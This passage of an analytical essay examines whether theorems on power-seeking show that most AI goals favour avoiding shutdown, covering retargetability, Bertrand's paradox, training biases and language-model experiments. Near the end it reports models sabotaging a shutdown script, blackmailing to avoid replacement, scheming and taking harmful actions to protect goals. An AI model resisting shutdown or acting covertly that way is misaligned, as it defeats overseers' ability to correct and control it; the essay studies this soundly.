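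The theorem can still apply to a restricted Θ, as it did when Pac-Man's designers always ranked the cherry above the apple. Adding plausible goals that favour B to Θ makes its conditions easier to meet, and adding ones that favour A makes them harder. Basing rewards on features can strengthen or weaken the tendency. In Turner's example, features raised the guarantee from a half to two-thirds, but a reward that depends only on whether Pac-Man is alive would reduce the odds to one to one, however many fruits there are. Someone who applies the theorem to a real system has to say which rewards people might actually use, and that depends partly on the designers.

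### Dreamland

Thorstad argues against the 2021 theorem by redescribing outcomes. He takes its environment, which has two rooms and a shutdown state, and replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. The theorem then implies that, for most distributions over reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room. With 100 dream states and four inner positions in the rooms, a far-sighted agent with distinct rewards does best in Dreamland in at least 100 of every 104 arrangements of those rewards, or about 96 per cent.

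Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible answers, and that both create problems for them. They can accept that most AI systems would enter Dreamland and stay there, but then we could easily remedy the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them much as it would value a single shutdown state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If a hundred states can matter no more than one, we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

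Few people would want to defend the first answer, because a system whose goal is to cure a disease gains nothing by counting sheep, however many kinds of sheep there are. The natural reply is to build on the second answer and treat two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that agents can care about. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, as shutdown did, while a cured disease and a clean floor still count as two. This restores the majority against shutdown without giving Dreamland a majority.

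The reply requires a new list of outcomes, since restricting Θ isn't enough. Suppose an agent values each of 100 dream states at 3 and three resting places elsewhere at 2, 1 and 0. If we keep all 103 outcomes on the list but allow only utility functions that value the dream states equally, the 3s have to stay in Dreamland, because no other number occurs a hundred times. Every allowed member of the orbit then favours Dreamland. If Dreamland is instead a single outcome, the four numbers have 24 arrangements, and 18 of them favour one of the resting places. Both versions allow the same goals but group them into different orbits.

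The reply also makes the count depend on a judgement about which goals are likely. An agent *can* care about almost anything, including the number of sheep it counts or the buttons it presses after its death, so we can merge such outcomes only by assuming that agents probably won't care about the difference. That's a reasonable assumption about systems that people train for useful work, but the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such assumptions. Defenders who make this assumption must also let critics argue that trained systems probably will distinguish between switching off and harming people.

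### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the general difficulty in 1888. Draw a chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, discusses three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end at random on the circle. The chord is longer if that end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
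- Choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, between zero and the radius. The chord is longer if the distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The methods all follow the principle of indifference, but they disagree because probability spread evenly under one description is uneven under another. Half of a chord's possible distances from the centre are less than half the radius, but the midpoints at those distances cover only a quarter of the circle's area. Similarly, shuffling item weights evenly doesn't shuffle screen rewards evenly. Bertrand blamed the infinite number of possible chords, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* the answer can depend on the description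 even though the list of outcomes is finite.

Marinoff's *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* argues that the original question is vague and that clearer versions of it have different but consistent answers. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that there is a single answer. He imagined someone throwing straws at the circle without being able to aim at its exact position. According to *Bertrand's Paradox*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, only the method based on distance, which gives 1/2, fits a rain of straws that carries no information about where the circle is. Charles Tyler later threw straws until 128 had hit the circle, and his measurements agreed. Jaynes claimed only that his approach would be more useful in practice, and thought that calling it more correct in principle might overstate the case.

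Shackel rejects both solutions as defences of the principle of indifference, and objects that Jaynes replaced the original question with a narrower one. He also rejects applying the principle to the methods themselves. Averaging the three answers gives 13/36, but adding a fourth method would change the average, and there is no basis for deciding which methods to include.

The retargetability theorem avoids Bertrand's paradox because Θ, A, B and the permutations are fixed before anything is counted. In Marinoff's terms, it applies only to clear versions of the question. The paradox arises when someone goes on to ask whether a "random goal" would favour survival without saying how the goal is drawn. Jaynes's narrower question has a definite answer because throwing straws is a definite process. To answer the equivalent question about an AI system, we would need to know how its parameter is produced.

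Some counts are still more trustworthy than others. Most goals favour leaving the first room of the temple whether we count screens or items, so that conclusion doesn't depend on a single description. The result for survival in the three-move game is less reliable, because the share of goals that favour it ranges from 20 to 96 per cent depending on the description. The two descriptions that give 20 per cent look unnatural, since they involve goals about which button to press, and this supports the usual view that survival is useful for most goals people would recognise. But that support comes from our judgement of which goals are natural, not from the permutations.

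### Fewer permutations

Someone who doubts that all the outcomes on a list are interchangeable can use fewer permutations. Paulom's result about invariant distributions also covers smaller groups, which assume less about the process but support fewer conclusions, as the item weights in *Montezuma's Revenge* show:

| Permutations in the group | What the process must treat alike | Guaranteed odds that the weights favour leaving |
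|---|---|---|
| All rearrangements of the four weights | Key, sword, torch and amulet | 3 to 1 |
| Rearrangements of three weights | Key, sword and torch | 2 to 1 |
| One swap, and no change | Key and sword | 1 to 1 |
| Rearrangements of the other three weights | Sword, torch and amulet | None |

With the single swap, the process can treat the torch and the amulet in any way, just as the swap of ghost and cherry left it free to treat the apple in any way. The last group is larger, but it never moves the key's weight, so it doesn't support any conclusion about leaving. Suppose the temple held no other key, and the process always gave the key a weight of 10 and shuffled −1, −2 and −3 among the other items. This process treats the sword, torch and amulet alike, yet the player would always stay in the first room, because leaving uses up the key. A conclusion about leaving requires at least one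 permutation that exchanges something in A with something in B. For an AI system that can shut down, this means assuming that the process is as likely to attach a given value to shutdown as to some alternative. That assumption is false if a designer deliberately rewards shutdown.

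## What happens to the count when designers and training favour some parameters?

A designer who deliberately rewards shutdown makes one member of an orbit much more likely than its variants. Learning can also break the symmetry after the designer has finished, by favouring some internal goals over others that would have earned the same reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that changing the reward would change those goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

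Designers and the learning process can break the symmetry independently. Suppose an engineer rewards an agent for reaching red crosses, then puts it in a room with a blue cross and a red ring. The engineer never chose between these two objects, so if the agent reliably goes for the cross, that preference came from the learning process. The probability of a goal therefore depends on how likely engineers are to write each reward function and how likely training on that function is to produce the goal.

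### How much bias the count can absorb

The proof of the theorem matches every A-favouring parameter with n B-favouring variants and never uses the same variant twice. Suppose each variant is at least r times as likely as the A-favouring parameter it came from. If that parameter has probability w, its variants have a total probability of at least nrw. Adding up all the A-favouring parameters gives

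P(the parameter favours B) ≥ n × r × P(the parameter favours A).

The odds of B over A are at least nr to 1. A permutation-invariant process has r = 1, which gives the earlier odds of n to 1. If utilities can be any real number, the same argument works with probability densities.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, n is 3 when the parameter is a list of weights for the four items. The table shows what the bound guarantees if the process favours weights that keep the player in the first room.

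| r | Guaranteed odds of leaving over staying | Lowest probability of leaving, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 1/3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1/10 | 3 to 10 | 23% |

Once r is below 1/n, the guaranteed odds are worse than even, so the theorem no longer shows that B is more likely. B may still be more likely, because nr is only a lower bound on the odds. Suppose the process makes one of the three variants a tenth as likely as the original and the other two as likely as the original. Then r is 1/10 and the bound gives 0.3 to 1, but the true odds are at least 2.1 to 1, the sum of the three ratios. The orbit may also contain B-favouring parameters that none of the chosen permutations produces.

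A designer needs a strong bias to overcome a large n. With n = 99, r must be 1/99 or less for the odds to fall to even, and 1/9,801 or less for the designer to be 99 per cent sure of A. This looks like a good reason to worry about systems that have many alternatives to shutdown.

But r often shrinks as n grows. Suppose an engineer rewards shutdown with 90 per cent probability and otherwise picks one of n alternatives at random. Each alternative is then 1/(9n) times as likely to be rewarded as shutdown. That makes r equal to 1/27 with three alternatives and 1/9,000 with a thousand, but nr is 1/9 in both cases because the engineer still rewards shutdown nine times in ten. Dividing the alternatives more finely increases n without changing what the engineer wants. So a large n is evidence for B only if there is reason to think r doesn't shrink as n grows.

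### Quitting at step 436

The forum commenter CharlesRW gives an example in which n is very large but hardly matters. A game lasts up to a million steps, and at each step the agent can quit or continue. Each possible reward function gives reward only for quitting at one particular step, so there are a million possible reward functions.

When an agent reaches step 436, 999,564 of the million reward functions give reward for quitting later, so they favour continuing. One gives reward for quitting now. The other 435 give reward for quitting at steps that have already passed, so they no longer favour either choice. Swapping step 436 with any later step turns the one function that favours quitting into one that favours continuing, so n = 999,564. But an engineer who wants the agent to quit at step 436 can write the reward function that gives reward for doing so. CharlesRW concludes that the theorems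 don't prevent anyone from training such an agent, because the engineer specifies the reward instead of drawing it from the million.

Training could still fail because of how the agent explores. An agent that began by tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to quit would almost never reach step 436 and discover the reward. The problem would be worse for a reward at step 900,000, even though that reward favours staying in the game for longer.

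CharlesRW's main example of selective training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This training is meant to concentrate probability on parameters that people like. As with Thorstad's list of crimes, adding members to a family of outcomes shouldn't make training favour that family. In the bound, n rises and r falls, leaving the odds unchanged.

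Jannes Elstner, whose article on the theorems had prompted CharlesRW's comment, replied that θ, as in Turner and Tadepalli's work, belongs to the training procedure and not to the agent. That doesn't weaken the example, since the engineer chooses the training procedure's parameter too. Elstner largely accepted that Turner's work shows only what happens when someone selects from an ensemble, and placed the most hope in a later result by Victoria Krakovna, in which the training reward isn't drawn at random. CharlesRW agreed that this result bears more directly on particular agents, though it still relies on counting options.

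### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, concede that training shapes goals to reflect people's preferences, and ask how much about those goals it leaves undetermined. They treat the agent's goal as a reward function it learns during training, which may differ from the one the engineers used.

An agent visits only some states during training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in those states are the best available. Krakovna and Kramar illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both goals that fit this training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

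The agent now reaches a state it has never visited. One action shuts it down permanently, and the others lead to more unvisited states. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can follow a policy that is certain to return to them. All rewards are zero or positive. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward once, but it receives a recurrent state's reward on every visit. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. As the discount rate γ approaches 1, V grows without limit.

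The proof swaps two rewards:

- Suppose shutdown is best under some goal in the set. Then its reward must be at least V times the reward of any recurrent state the agent can reach.
- Swap the rewards of shutdown and one recurrent state. Returning to that state now earns V times the old shutdown reward. If V is greater than 1, this beats the reward for shutting down, so shutdown is no longer best.
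- The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one did.
- Each recurrent state with V greater than 1 provides its own swap, and the resulting goals are all different. The number of such states is therefore n.

The training-compatible set now plays the role of Θ, so the count includes only goals that training hasn't ruled out. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour avoiding shutdown.

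Part of the tendency arises because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can receive another state's reward forever. This gives the other states an advantage regardless of how many states of each kind there are. Suppose γ is 0.9, so staying in a state forever is worth V = 10 times its reward, and the agent can stay in any of three states other than shutdown. If the four states have rewards of 100, 5, 2 and 0 in some order, shutdown is best only when it has the 100, which happens in a quarter of the arrangements. If the rewards are 10, 5, 2 and 0, shutdown is never best, because even when it has the 10, the agent can get 50 by staying in the state with reward 5.

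Negative rewards can reverse this advantage. Suppose shutdown is worth −1, and the only alternative is to stay in a state that gives −5 per step. With V = 10, staying is worth −50. After the swap, shutdown is worth −5 and staying is worth −10, so shutdown is still better. Engineers commonly use per-step penalties to make agents finish quickly. For example, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents a reward of −0.1 for every step in a maze that didn't reach the goal.

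The third step of the proof also requires the new situation to be separate from training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training. The swap also works only if the training states don't lead to the new ones. If they do, making a recurrent state more valuable could make an action the agent rejected in training better than the one it took, and the swapped goal would no longer fit the agent's training behaviour. Separate levels of a game meet this requirement, but an AI system might not if it could have reached the new situation during training and learned not to.

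*The Veto Variable* describes the result as replacing an idealised assumption of optimality with one of compatibility with training. This slightly overstates the change, since the agent in the proof still acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

### Where the random draw comes back

To turn a share of the goals in the training-compatible set into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from that set. They list this among their simplifying assumptions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls the assumption "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and considers it implausible. He adds that it needs a more precise statement when the set is infinite, perhaps by limiting rewards to a finite list of values.

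The conclusion can still hold if we assume only that, given everything that happened in training, swapping the rewards of shutdown and a recurrent state doesn't make a goal much less likely. With 99 recurrent states, if each swapped goal is at least r = 1/10 as likely as the original, the odds against shutdown are still at least 9.9 to 1. Someone who rejects the uniform draw therefore has to argue that training makes the swapped goals less likely than the originals by enough to offset their number.

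Random selection is easier to defend as a model of how agents behave in unfamiliar situations than as a model of how engineers choose reward functions. Engineers think hard about the reward they write, but they can't express a preference about situations they never imagined. CharlesRW, who rejected random selection for reward functions, found it more reasonable for unfamiliar situations, though still not realistic. Training can still favour some behaviours in a situation that the engineers never considered.

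Thorstad makes this point with an example like his earlier one about the old lady, but the person in it faces a new situation. Someone who has never seen an albino snake finds one unattended. They will probably walk away, however many bad options there are, because they have learned from other cases that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Thorstad argues that current AI systems learn similarly. They come to represent features such as snakes and theft, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

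This is a strong objection to treating the rewards of unvisited states as separate numbers. If a network computes an outcome's value from the outcome's features, raising the value of one unfamiliar state usually raises the value of similar ones. Elstner had argued that the proof should carry over to networks that process images, because it needs only some images that the network hasn't seen, and CharlesRW thought that plausible. But that argument shows only that a network can represent a swapped goal, which could still be far less likely than the original.

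An agent can still generalise consistently from its training and learn the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, trained on levels that ended with a coin, learned to run to the end rather than to get the coin. Thorstad expects an agent that has learned to respect people's requests to honour a well-explained request to shut down. But an agent that has learned from thousands of tasks never to stop before finishing could generalise just as consistently to refusing that request. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety. His objection undermines the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly, but it doesn't establish that learned goals favour shutdown.

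### Which way learning leans

Brown and Young's experiments show what kinds of goals training can produce. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different goal. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair.

The agents' choices in these new settings were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices between pairs of objects to give each object a score for that agent. For about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted from the scores which object the agent would choose more often. This gives some support to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that agents learn something like a goal.

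The experiments don't support a uniform draw. Agents tended to go for objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses were the most salient feature and the colour black the least. Values from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second goal didn't share the feature. When both goals shared a feature, its value grew stronger and the agent valued the new feature less. As a result, swapping the order of the two stages could change what the agent preferred in the end. The experiments show that learning breaks the symmetry, but they used small agents in a toy world with no shutdown option, so they don't show whether learning favours survival.

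A more general preference is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes networks as preferring simple functions even before training. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks in which the network's design alone can account for the preference. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that larger networks often show this bias and that researchers still can't fully explain it.

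Simplicity bias makes most members of a large orbit unlikely, because they give unrelated values to similar states and are therefore complicated. Moving a high reward from shutdown to one arbitrary state usually replaces a goal that is easy to describe with an odd one, so r is probably well below 1 for many of the swaps in Krakovna and Kramar's proof. B could still be likelier, because "finish whatever task you have" is also a simple goal, and it favours staying on without being a permuted version of a goal that favours shutdown. So simplicity bias weakens the counting argument more clearly than it weakens the conclusion.

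Training can also lead a network to rely on an easy cue instead of the one its designers intended, a problem known as shortcut learning. Running to the end of a CoinRun level looks like such a shortcut, since it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* tries to combine several preferences of this sort. It starts from the idea that training strengthens motivations that lead to well-rewarded behaviour. Many motivations can do this equally well, so other tendencies help to decide between them:

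- **Simplicity** may favour a single general motive, such as seeking reward, or wanting some long-term result and behaving well in order to be deployed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.
- **Speed** may favour a patchwork of habits tied to particular contexts, because they take less computation than reasoning from a distant goal.
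- **Imitation of human text**, together with a written statement of the values that developers want, may favour the intended motivations.

A system with a long-term goal would have reason to resist shutdown, so the first tendency can push towards B. A system with a patchwork of habits might behave much as it did in training, or might not be particularly goal-directed. The intended motivations would normally include accepting shutdown, which favours A. The behavioral selection model doesn't quantify these tendencies. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that an AI system's reflection on its own motives, which the model leaves out, might matter most.

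Learning can turn a goal of shutting down into a reason to stay on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a learner that confuses the reward for a state with the value of being in it, which includes rewards still to come. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Standing next to the off switch then has a value of 9, because shutdown is one step away. An agent that treats this 9 as a reward can collect it at every step by standing there and never pressing the switch. The discounted total is 90, compared with 10 for shutting down. The designers put all their weight on shutting down (A), and learning moved it to staying on (B). The argument describes a possible mechanism but doesn't show how often real training produces it.

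For large language models, some of the clearest evidence suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the training data. In *emergent misalignment*, further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 learning schedules on one model and one kind of data, and none improved the model's broader behaviour without worsening its fit to the training data. But Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans raises the possibility that good behaviour learned through narrow training could also spread.

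Tests of shutdown give mixed results. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve maths problems. Partway through, the researchers warned the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered further problems between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. These models had learned both to finish tasks and to follow instructions, and in most cases a clearer instruction was enough to make them comply rather than continue the task, although the number of ways to avoid shutdown stayed the same.

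## Do agents trained by gradient descent meet the conditions?

Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, called its weights, in many small steps to improve its performance. The theorem covers such a system only if its training process is retargetable through some input, such as the reward function. Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability for one very simple learner without a neural network. They argue informally that some agents that play *Montezuma's Revenge* are also trained in a retargetable way, and speculate that retargetability will become more widespread as training methods improve.

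### The five-armed bandit

The simple learner faces a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly pulls one of five arms, each with a fixed reward. A is arm 1, B is the other four arms, and the parameter is the list of five rewards. The learner keeps an estimate of each arm's reward and replaces it with the true reward when it pulls that arm. On most trials it pulls the arm with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it explores by pulling one of the other four at random. After T trials it stops exploring and always pulls the arm with the highest estimate.

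Once the learner has pulled the best arm, it will settle on it. At worst, it can reach that arm only by exploring, so it misses it on each trial with probability 1 − ε/4. This gives a lower bound:

P(the learner settles on the best arm) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ

With 100 trials and an exploration rate of 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 0.92. With 20 trials it is about 0.40.

If a list of payoffs makes the learner favour arm 1 over the other four together, arm 1 must have the highest payoff. Swapping its payoff with arm 2's makes arm 2 the best, so the learner settles on arm 2 at least 92 per cent of the time. Swapping with arm 3, 4 or 5 has the same effect for that arm. As with the five first moves in *Montezuma's Revenge*, no two swaps can produce the same list, so the learner is 4-retargetable. If all five payoffs differ, 96 of their 120 arrangements favour B.

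The proof has a small gap. Turner and Tadepalli allow any starting estimates, but if these are unequal, the learner can favour arm 1 even when it is not the single best arm. Suppose arms 1 and 2 both have a payoff of 5, the others have a payoff of 1, and the learner starts with an estimate of 5 for arm 1 and 0 for the rest. It discovers arm 2 with probability 0.92 and then chooses between the two at random, so it ends up with arm 1 about 54 per cent of the time. Swapping the two equal payoffs changes nothing, so the learner still favours arm 1. The result holds if the starting estimates are equal or if Θ excludes ties.

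With equal starting estimates, the learner doesn't need to be good at finding the best arm. It treats the arms alike, so swapping two arms' payoffs exactly swaps its chances of settling on them. If it settles on arm 1 more than half the time, then after arm 1's payoff is swapped with another arm's, it settles on that other arm more than half the time, whether it has had three trials or a hundred. A learner can therefore meet the conditions either by treating outcomes alike or by being competent enough to find the best outcome wherever it is. An agent in a video game rarely treats outcomes alike, because some are much harder to reach than others, so the argument has to rely on competence.

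### Getting out of the first room

DQN, a neural-network learner from 2015, isn't competent enough to meet the conditions. Suppose its reward depends only on which items the player holds at the end of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The standard version of DQN scored zero in the game, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. The player needs that key to get out of the first room, and all the other items are outside. DQN would therefore receive no reward during training, whatever the items were worth. Training it with a sword worth 100 would be the same as training it with a key worth 100, and no permutation of the items' values could make it leave the room.

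In the theorem's terms, DQN is not retargetable from staying to leaving. It even tends towards staying, because a procedure that never favours leaving counts as retargetable from leaving to staying, for every n.

Turner and Tadepalli contrast DQN with Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that can discover distant parts of the game and remember how to get back to them. They expect Go-Explore to respond to changes in the items' values because it can find the items. That is a reasonable inference from how well it explores, but they did not test it by training Go-Explore on permuted values.

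Turner and Tadepalli also give an example of an agent that can explore the first room and three more to its right. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with the key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with the sword and a key. Every item has a positive value and no two values are equal. They argue that an agent that stays must value the key above the sword, so swapping their values would make it leave to get the sword.

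But an agent that values both items does better with both than with the key alone. If the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, leaving yields 7 and staying yields 5. A competent agent therefore leaves under every allowed setting. It still counts as retargetable without the swap, but only because no setting favours staying. The swap would matter if values could be negative. With the key at 5 and the sword at −1, the agent stays, and after the swap it leaves and ends up with only the sword. If both values are negative, it does best with neither item, and swapping the values doesn't help.

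Turner and Tadepalli exclude the case in which every item is worth zero. Permuting four zeros gives the same four zeros, so the orbit has only one member. An agent that receives no reward tends to stay in the first room, so allowing this orbit would make the theorem's conclusion false. Very small rewards could cause the same problem in practice if they were too weak to change the network's default behaviour.

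### Does capability make training more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. They also expect that, under mild conditions, a learner whose behaviour approaches a retargetable procedure's will show the same tendency after a finite amount of training. Those conditions would have to deal with near-ties, because a learner may need far longer to tell payoffs of 1 and 1.000001 apart than payoffs of 1 and 5. No single amount of training may therefore be enough for every parameter.

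"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" (2022) argued that reinforcement learning agents weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn sequences of actions complex enough to be dangerous. That explanation is out of date. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has grown rapidly.

Greater competence removes the obstacle that kept DQN in the first room, but it doesn't guarantee retargetability. A system may be equally able to shut down and to prevent its shutdown, but its developers may have trained it so that hardly any request leads it to prevent shutdown. Users would then find it difficult to redirect the system toward preventing shutdown. Its developers might still be able to do so with different training, so whether the system is retargetable depends on whether the parameter is the user's request or the training.

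### What a proof for a neural network would need

A proof would have to specify three things:

- **The parameter.** This could be the reward function, the training data or the instructions in a prompt, along with the set Θ of allowed settings.
- **The permutations.** They must act on that parameter and keep it within Θ.
- **The flip.** Averaged over the chance elements of training, each permutation must reverse the trained behaviour for every allowed setting that favours A.

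Neural networks have many built-in permutations, but the most familiar ones don't help meet the conditions. Swapping two hidden units, the components between a network's input and its output, along with all their connections doesn't change the function the network computes, because the network adds up the units' contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. If the original network shuts down when asked, so does the rearranged one. These permutations therefore produce large orbits in which every member behaves identically.

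Training by gradient descent can meet the conditions in a one-step choice. Suppose a network has five output units, one for each arm of the bandit, and their starting weights come from the same random distribution. If gradient descent treats the units alike, swapping two arms' payoffs swaps the probabilities that the network learns to choose them. The network is then 4-retargetable for the same reason as the learner with equal starting estimates. This symmetry argument doesn't apply to the key and sword in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because the key is in the first room and the sword is several rooms away, and swapping their values doesn't change that.

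Pretraining breaks the symmetry even in a one-step choice. Before a language model receives any reward, it learns to predict human text, which gives it different associations with shutting down and with carrying on. It may therefore produce one reply far more readily than the other. Training can reinforce the rewarded reply only when the model gives it, which might be once in a hundred attempts. If the model never gives that reply, training has nothing to reinforce, as with DQN. A proof for a pretrained model would have to show that further training is strong enough to overcome these differences for every setting in Θ.

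Prompts raise another problem because an English instruction doesn't give each outcome a number that we can permute, as a reward function does. We could instead list the prompts and permute their positions, as with the six-number Pac-Man procedure, but the whole list would then be one orbit. Suitable permutations would exist exactly when at least n times as many prompts favour B as favour A, so the only general way to check the condition would be to test the prompts and count. The theorem was useful for utility functions because we could get the count from it without testing every function.

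### Reward is not necessarily the goal

Turner argued separately in 2022 that reward is generally not what a trained agent optimises, because reward works by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Turner and Tadepalli refer to this argument and note that they use the term "reward function" loosely.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens tendencies such as noticing rubbish and moving towards it. The robot might later work out that pressing the button changes its weights. But training hasn't strengthened any tendency to press the button, and a robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not to press it, since doing so might make it care about something else.

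In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training selects equally for agents that seek reward and agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things.

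The theorem requires only that permuting the reward function reverses the agents' behaviour, whether or not they want reward. But Turner's argument removes the easiest way to check this. We can work out what a reward-maximising agent will do after a permutation without retraining it. If reward only reinforces what the agent happens to do, however, permuting the rewards has no effect unless the agent encounters the changed rewards during training.

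Turner later wrote that treating reward as the agent's goal was a mistake, which the 2021 paper made very strongly and the 2022 paper made less strongly because it also discusses utility functions and learned policies. Turner still thinks the power-seeking theorems show something interesting, but about utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses to plan. The mathematics remains relevant on this reading, but a forecast then requires knowing which internal utility functions training tends to produce, which is the question behind the random-goals objection.

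Turner has revised part of the argument because of language models. In 2022 Turner assumed that agents wouldn't have the concept of reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. A pretrained model already has the concept. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't think ordinary reinforcement learning will produce it by itself.

### Giving a language model a different goal

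Language models respond to changes in their training and instructions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) quotes models that had become misaligned through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. When asked what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them, models fine-tuned on trivia gave answers such as world domination and self-preservation, while models fine-tuned on code mentioned stealing private data for profit. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly change what a model says about its goals, though stating a goal such as world domination is much easier than pursuing it.

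Goals in a prompt can also change what models do. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests agents for scheming, roughly the covert pursuit of aims that their operators wouldn't approve of. It compares agents given an explicit long-term goal, pressure, both or neither. Adding a goal raised the rate of scheming to 81 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 79 per cent for Qwen3-32B, 76 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 per cent for o1. Adding pressure as well made little difference. This experiment compares having a goal with having none, whereas the theorem compares a goal with its permuted variants, some of which might favour honest behaviour.

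Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, come closer to comparing goals. They tested the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 conflicts, made by pairing 14 goals with 18 harmful actions. In each conflict, the model could protect its goal only by taking the harmful action. Some harmful ways of protecting a goal involve seeking power, such as blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement, but others don't.

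In the simplest version, the model chose an option and then carried it out with a tool call, a command to a piece of software. It took the harmful action nearly always in 135 conflicts, almost never in 62, and at rates in between in the other 55. Jaipersaud and Creager had the model compare the goals with one another, and separately the harms, and gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. These two scores explained over half of the variation between conflicts. The model was more likely to cause harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe. So an assigned goal can redirect the model, but its effect depends on what the goal is about, which a count that treats all the goals as interchangeable would leave out.

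The count also depends heavily on how the model meets the conflict. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios and varied the form of the response and how much the model had to discover for itself:

| Situation | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| All facts given, model chooses between two labels | 38% |
| All facts given, model describes its next action | 48% |
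| All facts given, model makes one tool call | 74% |
| Mailbox, with the messages open and the harmful option stated | 45% |
| Mailbox, with the messages open but the option left to infer | 25% |
| Mailbox, with the messages for the model to find | 3% |

In 84 per cent of the runs behind the 3 per cent figure, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it, so the low rate comes mostly from runs that left the conflict unresolved. A more capable agent might find the relevant messages more often, which could raise the rate, though refusals could rise too. The same goals and harms can thus lead to harmful action in a majority of cases or in very few, so it is hard to say what "most goals" favour without also specifying the situation.

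### Most goals or only some?

In the simulations described in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments at the time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures by leading models in simulated work: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These cases show that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. But none of the four newer failures obviously serves survival or the acquisition of resources, so they don't show a common tendency towards B.

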